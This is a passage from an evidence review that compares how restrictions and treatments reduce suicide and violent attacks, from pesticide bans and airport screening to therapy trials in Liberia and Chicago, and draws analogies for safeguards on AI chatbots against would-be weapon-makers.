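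The study combines several kinds of indirect data and has no comparison group unaffected by the shortage. Singer (2026), in *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations*, praises it but argues that several forces probably acted together. The effect may also be temporary. Earlier controls on such chemicals often worked only briefly, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, and producers still have other chemicals and methods to try.

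If the explanation is correct, the shortage differed from the OxyContin change because it affected an ingredient that every supplier needed. Purdue changed one product among many, and its customers switched to other suppliers. For AI, a safeguard on one company's chatbot is more like Purdue's new pill, while a control on materials that every would-be weapon-maker needs is more like the shortage.

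### Metal detectors

American airports began to screen all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that without screening there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings of American aircraft from 1973 to 1976, when 11 took place. Some of the reduction may have come from a February 1973 agreement with the United States in which Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, agreed to prosecute or return them.

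Many of those hijackers wanted a free flight or a ransom and had little reason to attack anything else, but terrorists did have reason to. In 1993 the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler published an analysis of quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. They modelled several types of attack together to see whether a policy that reduced one type was followed by more of another. Hijackings fell after the metal detectors arrived, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them declined but assassinations rose again, apparently because terrorists attacked diplomats outside the embassies instead.

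A 2006 systematic review by Cynthia Lum and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration pooled the studies of airport screening. It found about six fewer hijackings per period, usually a quarter, and about seven more attacks of other kinds. Among more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, the reviewers found only seven evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure that were even moderately rigorous, and Enders and Sandler's work dominates the group. International terrorism was also growing for other reasons in the 1970s, and in a model that compares attacks before and after a single date, part of that growth can easily look like attackers switching from hijacking to other methods.

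The number of incidents is a poor measure of harm. Replacing six hijackings with seven other attacks may well have saved lives even though the total rose, because a hijacking endangers everyone on board, whereas an assassin usually has one target. Incident counts can also understate harm. Screening stopped many of the less determined hijackers, and hijackings stayed much rarer for decades, but on 11 September 2001 nineteen men who had passed through airport screening killed nearly 3,000 people in a morning.

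### Ordinary crime moves less than people expect

Criminologists have more evidence. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular place, such as better locks, lighting or cameras. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for displacement or substitution. Crime shifted in 26 per cent of them. In 27 per cent, crime also fell outside the protected area or among other targets, perhaps because offenders did not know exactly where the protection ended. Thirteen evaluations had enough data to compare the crime prevented with the crime displaced, and where crime did move to other places, the amount displaced was usually smaller. A later review of policing at crime hotspots, led by Bowers, reached a similar conclusion.

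The evaluations most often measured crime nearby, so they could miss an offender who changed his method or travelled across the city. Still, the findings are evidence against the idea that blocked offenders always go elsewhere. Many burglars act on an opportunity in an area they know, and the next opportunity may be less convenient.

Terrorists probably adapt more than burglars, because they care more about their aim than about convenience. The reviews are therefore a reasonable guide to how impulsive or half-hearted attackers would respond to an AI safeguard, but a poor guide to how the few persistent attackers who account for much of the catastrophic risk would respond.

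### Australia's firearms law

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within months Australia's governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, tighten licensing, and buy back the banned weapons. They destroyed about 650,000 guns. The restrictions applied to everyone, regardless of motive.

Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 Australian shootings with at least five murdered victims in the 18 years up to and including the 1996 Port Arthur massacre, and none in the next two decades. In 2018 they estimated that if the earlier rate had continued, the chance of a gap that long would have been about one in 200,000. That same year, a man in Western Australia shot six members of his family. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, using guns that one of them held legally. Even with those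 two attacks, mass shootings have been far rarer than before 1996.

Critics doubt the assumption behind the odds because the 13 shootings were clustered in about a decade, and a cluster may end by itself. Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker pointed out in 2011 that New Zealand, which had kept many of the weapons that Australia banned, had also gone more than ten years without a mass shooting. Their comparison looks weaker since 2019, when a gunman in Christchurch murdered 51 people with semi-automatic weapons. New Zealand then banned them too.

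People also committed mass killings without guns after 1996. An arsonist killed 15 people at a backpackers' hostel in Queensland in 2000, another killed 11 in a Sydney nursing home in 2011, and a driver killed six pedestrians in Melbourne in 2017. Nobody can tell whether any of these men would have used a gun under the old law. All three attacks killed fewer people than the Port Arthur shooting.

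The dispute over ordinary homicide is about earlier trends. Chapman and colleagues reported in 2016 that gun deaths of all kinds had been falling by 3 per cent a year before the law and fell by 4.9 per cent a year afterwards. The faster decline was statistically clear for suicide but not for homicide. Killings and suicides without guns had been rising before 1996 and also fell afterwards. This is evidence against people switching to other methods, but it also suggests that something other than the gun law was reducing violence. Chapman and colleagues concluded that it is impossible to say whether the law caused the change in gun deaths. Baker and McPhedran argued in 2006 that gun homicides had continued their earlier decline. Chapman's statistics on homicide are close to those of his critics, even though he had campaigned for gun control and they had ties to shooting organisations.

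Australia had so few gun murders, well under a hundred a year by the mid-1990s, that even a useful law might not clearly change the homicide rate. The evidence on mass shootings is better, mainly because the change was so large, but it still comes from one country and one date.

### Preparation gives others a chance to intervene

A restriction can also help by making an attack slower and more complicated, even if it doesn't stop the attacker, because each extra errand or meeting is another chance to make a mistake or attract attention. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), a brief from a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, tested this using the American Terrorism Study, a database built from federal court cases. It covers 504 plots in the United States from 1980 to 2015. For 342 of them, the researchers could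 count the known preparatory acts, such as buying a weapon or meeting to discuss the plan.

| Known preparatory acts | Plots | Carried out at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 147 | 68.0% |
| 3–5 | 64 | 60.9% |
| 6–10 | 50 | 54.0% |
| More than 10 | 81 | 23.5% |

The pattern fits the idea that complexity exposes attackers, but much of it could also result from how the data were gathered. Most of the acts come from indictments. When the police discover a plot early, they may follow it for months, sometimes with an informant at the meetings, and prosecutors then list everything they recorded. An attacker who acts alone and dies in the attack never stands trial, and investigators may learn of only one or two of his preparations. So although more acts can make a plot more likely to fail, failure can also raise the number of acts that become known. The sudden drop in the last row, after a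 gentle decline in the first three, is consistent with a group of heavily investigated plots.

The missing cases support the same conclusion. Of the plots with a count of acts, 54 per cent succeeded, compared with 60 per cent of the 475 plots for which START knew the number of participants. The researchers apparently found it harder to count the acts in successful plots. The database also leaves out people who gave up before anyone noticed them. This omission would make friction look less effective than it is, because friction most completely stops those who abandon a difficult plan.

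The brief also reports that plots with up to three weeks of known planning succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent of those with three to four months and 60 per cent of those that took longer. The 38 per cent figure is based on only 16 plots, so the dip may be noise. Perhaps the longest plots did better because people who can keep a plan secret for half a year are unusually careful.

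Groups of four or more succeeded 73 per cent of the time and lone attackers 50 per cent. START suggests that a group can divide the work so that no member does enough to attract notice. If so, an AI system that did some of the planning could give a lone attacker part of a group's advantage without the risk that a companion talks to the police. The brief has no data to test this.

A plot counts as a "success" here if the attack took place at least in part. Environmental extremists were behind a quarter of the plots, and an arson that destroyed an empty building counts the same as a massacre. The figures therefore do not measure how friction affects the number of deaths.

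### Attackers use what they can get

Recent attackers have mostly chosen simple weapons. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, covers 39 attacks and 35 foiled plots with signs of extremism or online radicalisation. Firearms featured in 69 per cent of the 74 cases, explosives in 23 per cent, and blades, incendiary devices and vehicles in 8 to 14 per cent each. About a fifth of the cases involved more than one type of weapon. One attacker using a vehicle in New Orleans caused 14 of the year's 50 deaths.

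None of the 74 cases involved a chemical or biological weapon, but that is too few cases to show that such plots never happen. Even if they made up as much as 4 per cent of all cases, a single year's 74 cases could still include none. The catalogue also leaves out cases with too little public information to assess, including an estimated 100 to 500 school threats.

Guns are easy to buy in most of the United States, and an American attacker might prefer them even if they were not. In Britain, where guns are hard to obtain, the men who attacked Westminster and London Bridge in 2017 used vehicles and knives. They killed five and eight people respectively, probably fewer than they could have killed with rifles. It seems that many attackers settle for what is available, and that their second choice is often less deadly.

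### When a switch to another weapon saves lives

Drug users who switched from OxyContin to heroin moved to something more dangerous, whereas an attacker who cannot make a weapon of mass destruction and uses a gun instead moves to something less dangerous. The 2025 attacks in the United States killed an average of 1.3 people each. Suppose a biological attack would kill 100,000 people if it worked, and an attacker who cannot get help with it always carries out a conventional attack instead. The expected number of deaths that the restriction prevents then depends on how likely the biological attack was to work.

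| Chance that the biological attack works | Expected deaths if he tries it | Expected deaths if he switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 77,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1.3 |

In the last row, the restriction averts almost 99 per cent of the expected deaths even though every attacker switches to a conventional attack. A suicide researcher would record this as complete method substitution, but the restriction would still be a great success. The lives saved are a probability and will never appear in statistics, unlike the deaths from the conventional attack. A government that judged its policy by the number of attacks would conclude that it had achieved nothing, because that number would not change.

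An attacker who has almost no chance of making a biological weapon does less harm while he keeps trying than he would with a gun. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had ample money and trained scientists. It spent years on biological weapons in the early 1990s and apparently killed nobody with them. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, fewer than some lone gunmen have killed. Steering such a group towards conventional weapons sooner could have led to more deaths.

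A restriction on AI helps most when the AI would have greatly raised an attacker's chance of success. If a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out a biological attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, refusing to help him prevents far more harm than a conventional attack is likely to cause. If it raises the chance only to two in a million, refusing does little good and might do harm if he turns to a rifle instead. The break-even point also depends on the attacker. For someone able to kill 14 people by conventional means, as in New Orleans, the two kinds of attack have equal expected harm when the biological one has about one chance in 7,000 of working.

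Averages also hide the difference between many small attacks and one enormous one. Societies recover from shootings, and police and hospitals know how to respond, but a pandemic could overwhelm both. Anyone who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes would accept the switch at much longer odds than the table suggests.

All of this assumes that the attacker changes weapons. If he instead takes the same request to another company's chatbot, or to an open-weight model of similar ability, he has only changed supplier, as many OxyContin users did when they bought generic oxycodone. The expected harm is then the same as before.

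## Trials of treating the causes of suicide

Treating causes, if it works, avoids the substitution that undermined the reformulation of OxyContin. Researchers have recorded suicidal thoughts or behaviour in more than a thousand randomised trials, while almost no studies of restrictions have used such a strong design. But hardly any of those trials were large enough to show whether a treatment prevented deaths.

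### A thousand trials and small effects

The largest meta-analysis, which Kathryn Fox and colleagues published in 2020, pooled 1,125 randomised trials of medicines, talking therapies and other kinds of help, carried out over almost 50 years. *Early interventions for self-harm among children and young people* reports that the effects were uniformly small and that treatments had not become more effective over that time. The philosopher Michael Cholbi adds, in *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* on the Blog of the APA, that the most common treatments did not significantly reduce attempts or deaths.

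Two later papers added newer trials to the same data. *Efficacy of psychotropic medications on suicide and self-injury* (Huang, Harris and colleagues, 2022) analysed 718 trials of psychiatric medicines. On average, the medicines lowered the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour by 8 per cent. For deaths, the odds ratio was 0.92, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.10. An odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment, and for rare events it is almost the same as a ratio of rates. The odds of a suicide attempt were 25 per cent higher with medicine, though the interval only just excluded no difference.

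The results for people under 18 were no better. *Efficacy of interventions for suicide and self-injury in children and adolescents* (Harris, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found no overall benefit in 110 trials (risk ratio 1.06, interval 0.99 to 1.14). The estimate for deaths was 0.77, but it came from six comparisons and its interval (0.47 to 1.26) includes no effect.

These averages are a poor test of treating suicidal people, because most of the medicine trials were designed for another purpose. Researchers typically tested a drug for depression or schizophrenia for about eight weeks and also recorded suicidal behaviour. Fewer than 4 per cent of the studies that Huang and colleagues included required participants to have a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and more than half of the patient samples excluded anyone who seemed to be at risk. Nearly two fifths of the comparisons set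 one active treatment against another, which cannot show whether either is better than nothing. Huang and colleagues did not find clearly larger effects in trials that recruited suicidal people, but there were very few of those trials. The data are fairly good evidence that ordinary psychiatric medicine does not prevent much suicidal behaviour as a by-product, but much weaker evidence about treatments for people who have just tried to kill themselves.

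### Why trials can seldom count deaths

*Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* (Roncete, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about 439 suicides per 100,000 people in the year after they harm themselves, 37 times the rate in the general population. Even at that rate, more than 99.5 per cent of them do not die by suicide that year.

The median trial in Roncete and colleagues' review had 185 participants. At that rate, one would expect 0.8 suicides in a year among them, treated and untreated together, and more than two in five such trials would record none. The table shows roughly how many people a one-year trial would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect on deaths at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

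| Participants | True effect on suicides | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recently harmed themselves | Halved | 21,000 |
| Recently harmed themselves | Down by a third | 53,000 |
| General population | Halved | 800,000 |
| General population | Down by a third | 2,000,000 |

Roncete and colleagues found 60 trials of treatments that began within a month of self-harm, with 22,654 participants in total. That is barely enough to detect a halving of suicides if all the trials had tested the same treatment for a year. There is even less evidence on programmes for men, who account for most suicides in most countries. Only one study in the review *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* reported deaths, and there were none in either group.

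Most researchers therefore measure suicidal thoughts, self-harm or attempts, and hope that deaths follow the same pattern. When a review of such trials finds no significant effect on deaths, we can't tell whether the treatment is useless or saves many lives. Mass killings are far rarer than suicides, so trials can't measure effects on them either.

### Treatments with better results

*Strategies to prevent death by suicide* (Riblet, Shiner and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 72 trials, counting only deaths by suicide as the outcome. The first three rows of the table show its most promising results. The last row comes from *Effects of lithium on suicide and suicidal behaviour* (Nabi, Stansfeld and colleagues, 2022).

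| Treatment | Suicides with it | Suicides without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) brief contact | 3 of 1,041 | 24 of 987 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.42) |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for suicide prevention | 3 of 514 | 10 of 526 | 0.34 (0.12 to 1.03) |
| Lithium, trials up to 2015 | 1 of 313 | 6 of 306 | 0.23 (0.05 to 1.02) |
| Lithium, trials since 2000 | 2 of 1,278 | 5 of 1,300 | 0.41 (0.03 to 2.49) |

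In the WHO programme, patients who have attempted suicide have one educational session, and then a trained person phones or visits them regularly for up to 18 months. The programme saved one life for every 47 people in it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But all three trials took place in low- and middle-income countries, where patients may otherwise get very little care. Riblet and colleagues also found no evidence that letters or phone calls alone prevent deaths.

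Roncete and colleagues pooled seven trials of brief contact that followed participants for more than a year, including newer trials from Australia and France, and still found fewer suicides (odds ratio 0.34, confidence interval 0.15 to 0.79). The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, was 0.07 to 1.62, so a health service that copies the programme cannot be confident of the same result.

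Contact also seems to reduce attempts. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) found 28 per cent lower odds of another attempt across 23 trials. Roncete and colleagues found no significant reduction in repeated self-harm, but the two reviews conflict less than their summaries suggest. Roncete and colleagues' best estimates favoured treatment at all three lengths of follow-up, by 12 to 23 per cent. They also counted self-harm by people who did not mean to die, and found signs that treatment works better for people who did mean to die.

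It is unclear why contact works. The editorial *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* describes a meta-analysis in which brief interventions reduced suicide attempts and brought more people into care but did not relieve depression. A phone call may weaken the intention to die, at least for a while, without curing the underlying illness.

The evidence for problem-solving therapy is weaker than its main result implies. Roncete and colleagues report 55 per cent lower odds of suicide after six to 12 months, with an interval for the odds ratio of 0.29 to 0.70. By a rough calculation, an interval that narrow would ordinarily require about 90 deaths. At the suicide rate above, observing that many would take more people than all 60 trials enrolled. The statistical correction they used can produce intervals that are too narrow when a few small trials happen to have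 similar results. The individual trials had mixed results, and the effect was absent in a longer-term analysis that included trials without any deaths.

Other talking therapies have shown better results for suicide attempts than for deaths. *Comparative Effectiveness of Individual, Group, Family and Combined Therapy Formats on Suicidality* found that individual therapy reduced attempts by 25 per cent (interval 13 to 35 per cent), while group therapy had no clear effect. In six trials pooled by *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm*, 17 of 318 treated adolescents attempted suicide, against 35 of 317 in the comparison groups. *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents* found that dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to tolerate distress and manage strong emotions, lowered the share of adolescents who harmed themselves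 by 12 percentage points in three trials. The trials were too small to show whether it also reduced suicide attempts.

One dispute is about how much benefit these trials fail to detect. Itzhaky, Davaasambuu and colleagues, in *Twenty-six years of psychosocial interventions to reduce suicide risk in adolescents*, found that the special treatments did little better than the control treatment, but both groups improved. Perhaps ordinary care helps a lot. But people usually enter a trial at one of the worst points in their lives, and many would have felt better later anyway.

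Attendance is another problem, which a pesticide ban avoids because it does not depend on the cooperation of the people it protects. In one Chinese trial that Roncete and colleagues describe, only 6.1 per cent of the people assigned to cognitive behavioural therapy received any. The trial could hardly have shown whether the therapy works, but it did show the effect of offering therapy that few people take up.

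Safety planning is partly a restriction, because a clinician helps the patient to put dangerous items out of reach as well as to write down warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes a study by Barbara Stanley and colleagues of 1,640 emergency patients at American veterans' hospitals. Those who received a plan and follow-up calls were about 45 per cent less likely to show suicidal behaviour over six months and about twice as likely to attend outpatient care. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the result, and the study cannot separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from planning on its own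 in five studies of young people.

### The dispute over lithium

Lithium, a long-established medicine for bipolar disorder, is the only drug for which Huang and colleagues found a significant reduction in deaths (about 77 per cent). Many psychiatrists regard the effect as proven, but Nabi and colleagues objected that earlier meta-analyses may exaggerate it because they left out every trial without a suicide, which the standard method cannot use. When Nabi and colleagues included these trials, the result was inconclusive.

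Bschor, Adli and colleagues (2022), in *Letter of response to Nabi*, called it puzzling that Nabi's team had excluded 15 trials from before 2000. Moncrieff, Plöderl and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence does not confirm that lithium prevents suicide*, replied that old trials may have failed to report suicides, and that a leading earlier analysis had compared only 244 people on lithium with 241 on placebo. Nabi and colleagues had already added the older trials as a check and found two suicides among 1,953 people on lithium and seven among 1,784 others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

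Both lithium rows in the table contain seven deaths. If one person had died in the other group, either result would look quite different. A trial with no deaths contains little information about the ratio of the risks, so leaving such trials out probably distorts the odds ratio less than Nabi and colleagues suggest. However, leaving them out makes the number of lives saved look larger.

Counting attempts as well as deaths hasn't settled whether lithium works. *Prevention of suicidal behavior with lithium treatment* combined suicides and attempts in 13 trials and found that the odds were about half as high with lithium, but it again left out trials without events. Nabi and colleagues found non-fatal suicidal behaviour in 6.3 per cent of people on lithium and 6.5 per cent of those not on it. The largest recent trial, in 519 American veterans, stopped early because lithium seemed to make no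 difference. *History of Suicide Prevention with Lithium Treatment* calls that trial inconclusive because blood levels of lithium were low, treatment was short, and the researchers had excluded patients at relatively high risk. Those criticisms are reasonable, and lithium may well prevent suicides in people with mood disorders, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Alcohol, income and schools

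Social and economic measures can reach people who never see a doctor. Alcohol is one target because drinking can deepen despair and weaken self-control. *Alcohol consumption per capita and suicide* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 studies and found that each extra litre of alcohol per head was associated with a 3.59 per cent higher suicide rate. If the association is causal, a country with 1,000 suicides a year would prevent about 35 of them by drinking one litre less per head, roughly the share that Toronto's barrier prevented at its bridge.

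The design does not establish cause, because unemployment or social upheaval could increase both drinking and suicide. The best-known natural experiment is Mikhail Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign in the Soviet Union, which began in 1985. Male suicides fell by roughly a third within a few years and rose again after the campaign lapsed. This supports a causal link, but political hopes also rose and fell in those years. A limit on alcohol sales also has features of both strategies, because it restricts a product in order to change what people want to do.

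The evidence on cash is stronger. In 2007 Indonesia began paying poor families who took their children to school and to health checks. Cornelius Christian, Lukas Hensel and Christopher Roth reported in 2019 that the payments reduced suicides by 0.36 per 100,000 people a year, or 18 per cent. They used both a randomised experiment and the programme's gradual expansion across the country, which supports a causal interpretation. They also found that poor harvests increased suicides, but less where families received the payments. The main doubts are about the data and whether the result would hold in richer countries. The recorded suicide rate was only about two per 100,000, and many suicides may have gone unreported.

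Unemployment support may also reduce suicide, but the evidence is less certain. The National Suicide Research Foundation's *Evidence synthesis to inform Ireland's next suicide reduction strategy* (2025) lists unemployment benefits as protective, but notes that few studies have tested measures of this kind. Jonathan Cylus and colleagues compared American states from 1968 to 2008 and found that suicides rose less after unemployment increased where benefits were more generous. Comparing each state with itself over time accounts for permanent differences between states, but a state that raises benefits may also change other policies, which could explain some of the effect.

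William Dow and colleagues used similar comparisons for wages and checked that suicides had not been falling before the changes. They estimated that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduced suicides other than drug overdoses by 2.7 per cent among adults without a college education. This is somewhat better evidence of cause, though weaker than a randomised trial.

Several school programmes have been tested in randomised trials. In the largest European trial, Danuta Wasserman and colleagues assigned 168 schools with about 11,000 pupils to different programmes. A year after a short course on mental health and coping, 0.7 per cent of pupils reported a first suicide attempt, compared with 1.5 per cent in the control schools. Random assignment supports the conclusion that the course reduced reported attempts, but no pupil in the trial died by suicide, so it cannot show an effect on deaths.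 Harris and colleagues pooled results from school programmes and estimated a 19 per cent reduction in suicidal thoughts and behaviour, though the interval just includes no effect. According to a summary by the National Suicide Research Foundation, a Cochrane review of 51 studies found the effect of programmes for all pupils uncertain.

### A fair comparison with restrictions

The National Suicide Research Foundation, which did not consider medicines, rated the evidence as strong for only two approaches, means restriction and cognitive behavioural therapy for adults. The evidence on means restriction includes deaths, whereas the case for the therapy is mainly that it reduces self-harm.

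The effect of a restriction on suicide deaths is easier to detect than the effect of a treatment. A national ban affects millions of people, so researchers can count thousands of deaths, and they compare the ban with having no ban. A treatment trial has a few hundred participants, often excludes those at greatest risk, and usually compares the treatment with the care patients already receive, so it can measure only what the new treatment adds. Sri Lanka's pesticide bans of 2008–11 lowered total suicides by about 14 per cent. A typical trial of an equally effective treatment would have almost no chance of finding a statistically significant reduction in deaths.

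Natural experiments can also make a measure look better than it is. Too and colleagues rated 14 of 16 studies of suicide sites as having a moderate risk of bias, often because the studies did not allow for existing trends. Allison Milner and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of training family doctors to prevent suicide. Suicides fell significantly after the training when researchers compared the same place before and after, but not when they compared it with other regions. Many researchers relied on before-and-after studies for bridges and gas, and by that standard doctor training would count as a success.

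Few randomised trials have tested means restriction. Riblet and colleagues found only one that met their criteria, a trial of a shared pesticide store in Indian villages. The larger Sri Lankan trial of locked boxes for pesticides found no clear benefit. Boxes are a much weaker measure than a ban, so this result does not cast doubt on bans. But it does suggest that part of the gap in results between restricting means and treating causes comes from how researchers studied them. Study design is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the better studies of pesticide bans allowed for earlier trends and still found fewer deaths.

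Trial results can also overstate how many suicides treatment would prevent, because their percentages apply only to the people treated. Suppose that 15 per cent of the people who die by suicide had been in hospital after self-harm within the previous year. A programme that reached all of them and halved their risk would prevent 7.5 per cent of suicides. If it reached half of them, it would prevent less than 4 per cent.

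Services could in principle reach more people, since Homan and colleagues report that 80 per cent of those who die by suicide had contact with healthcare in their last year. But it is hard to know whom to treat. Cholbi cites a researcher who found that experts predict future suicidal thoughts about as well as a coin flip. Restrictions, cash payments and alcohol taxes avoid this problem because they apply to everyone, or to everyone below a certain income.

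### Benefits that death counts miss

Nearly everyone who gets treatment after self-harm would have survived the year without it. For them, the benefit of good treatment is less distress, fewer injuries and perhaps a return to work or to their families. Indonesia's payments also supported children's health and schooling, and lower alcohol consumption reduces road deaths, liver disease and violence. A bridge barrier has few such additional benefits, but some restrictions have them, such as catalytic converters, which also clean the air.

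Treatment can also do harm that death counts don't measure. Cholbi points out that people hospitalised against their will may lose jobs and friends and come out traumatised, and that psychiatric medicines have side effects. These harms affect many patients who would never have killed themselves.

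## Trials of reducing the intention to harm others

People who want to hurt others rarely ask for help to stop, but some accept it when it is offered. Researchers can detect the effects of such offers more easily than those of suicide treatment, because robbers and gang members commit enough crimes in a year for a change to be measurable. Hardly any trials involve would-be terrorists, and none involve people planning mass murder.

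### Robbers in Liberia

The longest trial began in Monrovia, Liberia, a few years after the country's civil wars. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) followed 999 men, aged 25 on average, who were involved in crimes such as drug dealing, pickpocketing and robbery. A public draw assigned about half of them to eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which tries to change behaviour by changing habits of thought. Groups of 20 met three times a week for three or four hours. The researchers knew of no counselling psychologists in Liberia, so a local charity trained the group leaders, most of them former fighters or criminals. After the last session, about half of all the men won $200 in a surprise second draw. Therapy and cash together cost about $530 per man.

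The researchers combined seven measures, including theft, fighting and carrying a weapon, into one index of antisocial behaviour. The table shows the difference from men who got neither therapy nor cash, in standard deviations. A difference of −0.25 means roughly that the average treated man behaved better than 60 per cent of the comparison group.

| Offer | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
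|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

After ten years, men in the comparison group reported an average of 1.8 thefts or robberies in the previous two weeks. Those who had been offered therapy, with or without cash, reported about half as many.

The effect of therapy and cash together lasted. The effect of therapy alone seemed to fade within a year and then, oddly, recover. According to the paper's abstract, therapy alone had a significantly greater effect at ten years than at one year, but the test in the paper gives a p-value of 0.41, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The ten-year effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The cash raised incomes for only a few months. Blattman and colleagues suspect that it helped by giving the men time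 to practise their new habits without having to steal for food.

Nearly all the benefit was among the quarter of men whose behaviour was most antisocial at the start. After ten years, their index was 0.91 standard deviations lower with therapy and 1.25 lower with therapy and cash.

These results rely on the men's own reports. During the one-year survey, Liberian researchers checked the answers by spending several days getting to know 240 of the men and asking about theft, gambling, marijuana and homelessness. Their findings matched the survey answers about 80 per cent of the time, with no clear sign that treated men hid more than untreated men. Neither therapy nor cash reduced deaths. After ten years, 103 of the men had died. About a quarter of these deaths were violent, mostly killings by mobs who suspected the men of theft.

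### Teenagers in Chicago

Becoming a Man is a programme for teenage boys in poor parts of Chicago, who meet a counsellor in small groups for an hour a week during the school day. *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) reports two randomised trials of the programme, one with 2,740 boys in 2009–10 and one with 2,064 in 2013–15. Only about half of the boys offered a place ever attended, and those who did in the earlier trial came to 13 sessions on average. Taking part still reduced arrests for violent crime by 45 per cent in the earlier trial and by 50 per cent in the second year of the later one. Averaged over all the boys offered a place, the programme prevented about half as many of these arrests per boy.

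In the earlier trial, arrests fell only while the programme was running, and the researchers had no follow-up data for the later trial. The effect on schooling lasted longer, and boys who took part in the earlier trial were 12 to 19 per cent more likely to graduate.

The programme may also have become less effective as it grew. Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Challenges to Social Impact*, compared its effect in different years with the number of boys enrolled across the city. In the years with the highest enrolment, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero, but they also could not rule out that it had stayed the same. A possible reason for any decline is that good counsellors are scarce and their pay had not risen much.

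Two other Chicago programmes have had encouraging but mixed results. Choose to Change combines six months of group therapy with intensive mentoring. *Longer-Term Impacts of a Youth Behavioral Science Intervention* (Abdul-Razzak, Hallberg and colleagues, 2025) found that young people offered the programme were 23 per cent less likely to be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They were also less likely to be arrested for any crime, an effect that lasted up to four years. But the total number of arrests did not change, so those who were still arrested were apparently arrested more often.

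READI Chicago offered therapy and an 18-month job to men at extreme risk of being shot or shooting someone. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 2,456 men. Over 20 months, the comparison group suffered 11 shootings and homicides per 100 men. The trial's main measure, an index of serious violence, did not change significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 per cent, but after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, this could be chance (p = 0.13). Arrests for other serious violent crimes rose by 13 per cent among participants, according to *Combating Gun Violence with Job Opportunities and Therapy*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

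The best results were among men referred by outreach workers, whose arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent. This result held after the adjustment. The decline was concentrated among the men whom a computer model also rated as high-risk, so combining local knowledge with statistics may work better than using either alone.

### What the therapy changes

Cognitive behavioural therapy starts from the idea that people often act on thoughts they have not examined. Suppose a teacher tells a boy to sit down. The boy takes this as a challenge to his reputation, which would be dangerous to ignore on his street, and shouts back. A counsellor would help him notice that thought and ask whether the teacher might have meant something else. The boy then practises a different response, first in role-play and later in real situations, and talks through how it went. With enough practice, the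 new response should take less effort.

In one exercise from Becoming a Man, a boy has 30 seconds to get a ball out of his partner's fist. Almost everyone uses force. The counsellor then points out that nobody asked for the ball, and the partner usually says he would have handed it over.

Heller and colleagues tested whether the programme makes boys take longer to decide how to act. They had about half of the boys in the later trial play a game in which a classmate seemed to have provoked them. Boys from the programme took 80 per cent longer to decide what to do, but they retaliated about as much as the others. The programme seems to have made them more deliberate without making them kinder in general. Some boys even learn to be more assertive, because they do not stand up for themselves when they need to.

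The Liberian therapy also taught planning, self-control and an identity as an ordinary member of society. After ten years, men who had received therapy and cash were more willing to wait for a larger reward, but the researchers found no clear change in their values. Carpena, Paula and colleagues (2023), in *Combining cash transfers and cognitive behavioral therapy to reduce antisocial behavior*, tested whether self-control, patience, or the mental skills used to plan and concentrate could explain the trial's results, and found that only patience had changed.

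Therapy that teaches people to stop and think may keep a man from drawing a knife on impulse, but it is doubtful that it would prevent a planned massacre. Someone who has planned an attack for six months has already had time to think, and more patience could make him more dangerous. None of these trials tested the therapy on people planning such attacks.

### Programmes against extremism

Programmes for extremists aim at deradicalisation, which means giving up the beliefs that justify violence, or at disengagement, which means leaving the group or no longer taking part in violence, whatever the person still believes. They may offer mentoring, religious or political discussion, job training, psychiatric care or help with housing.

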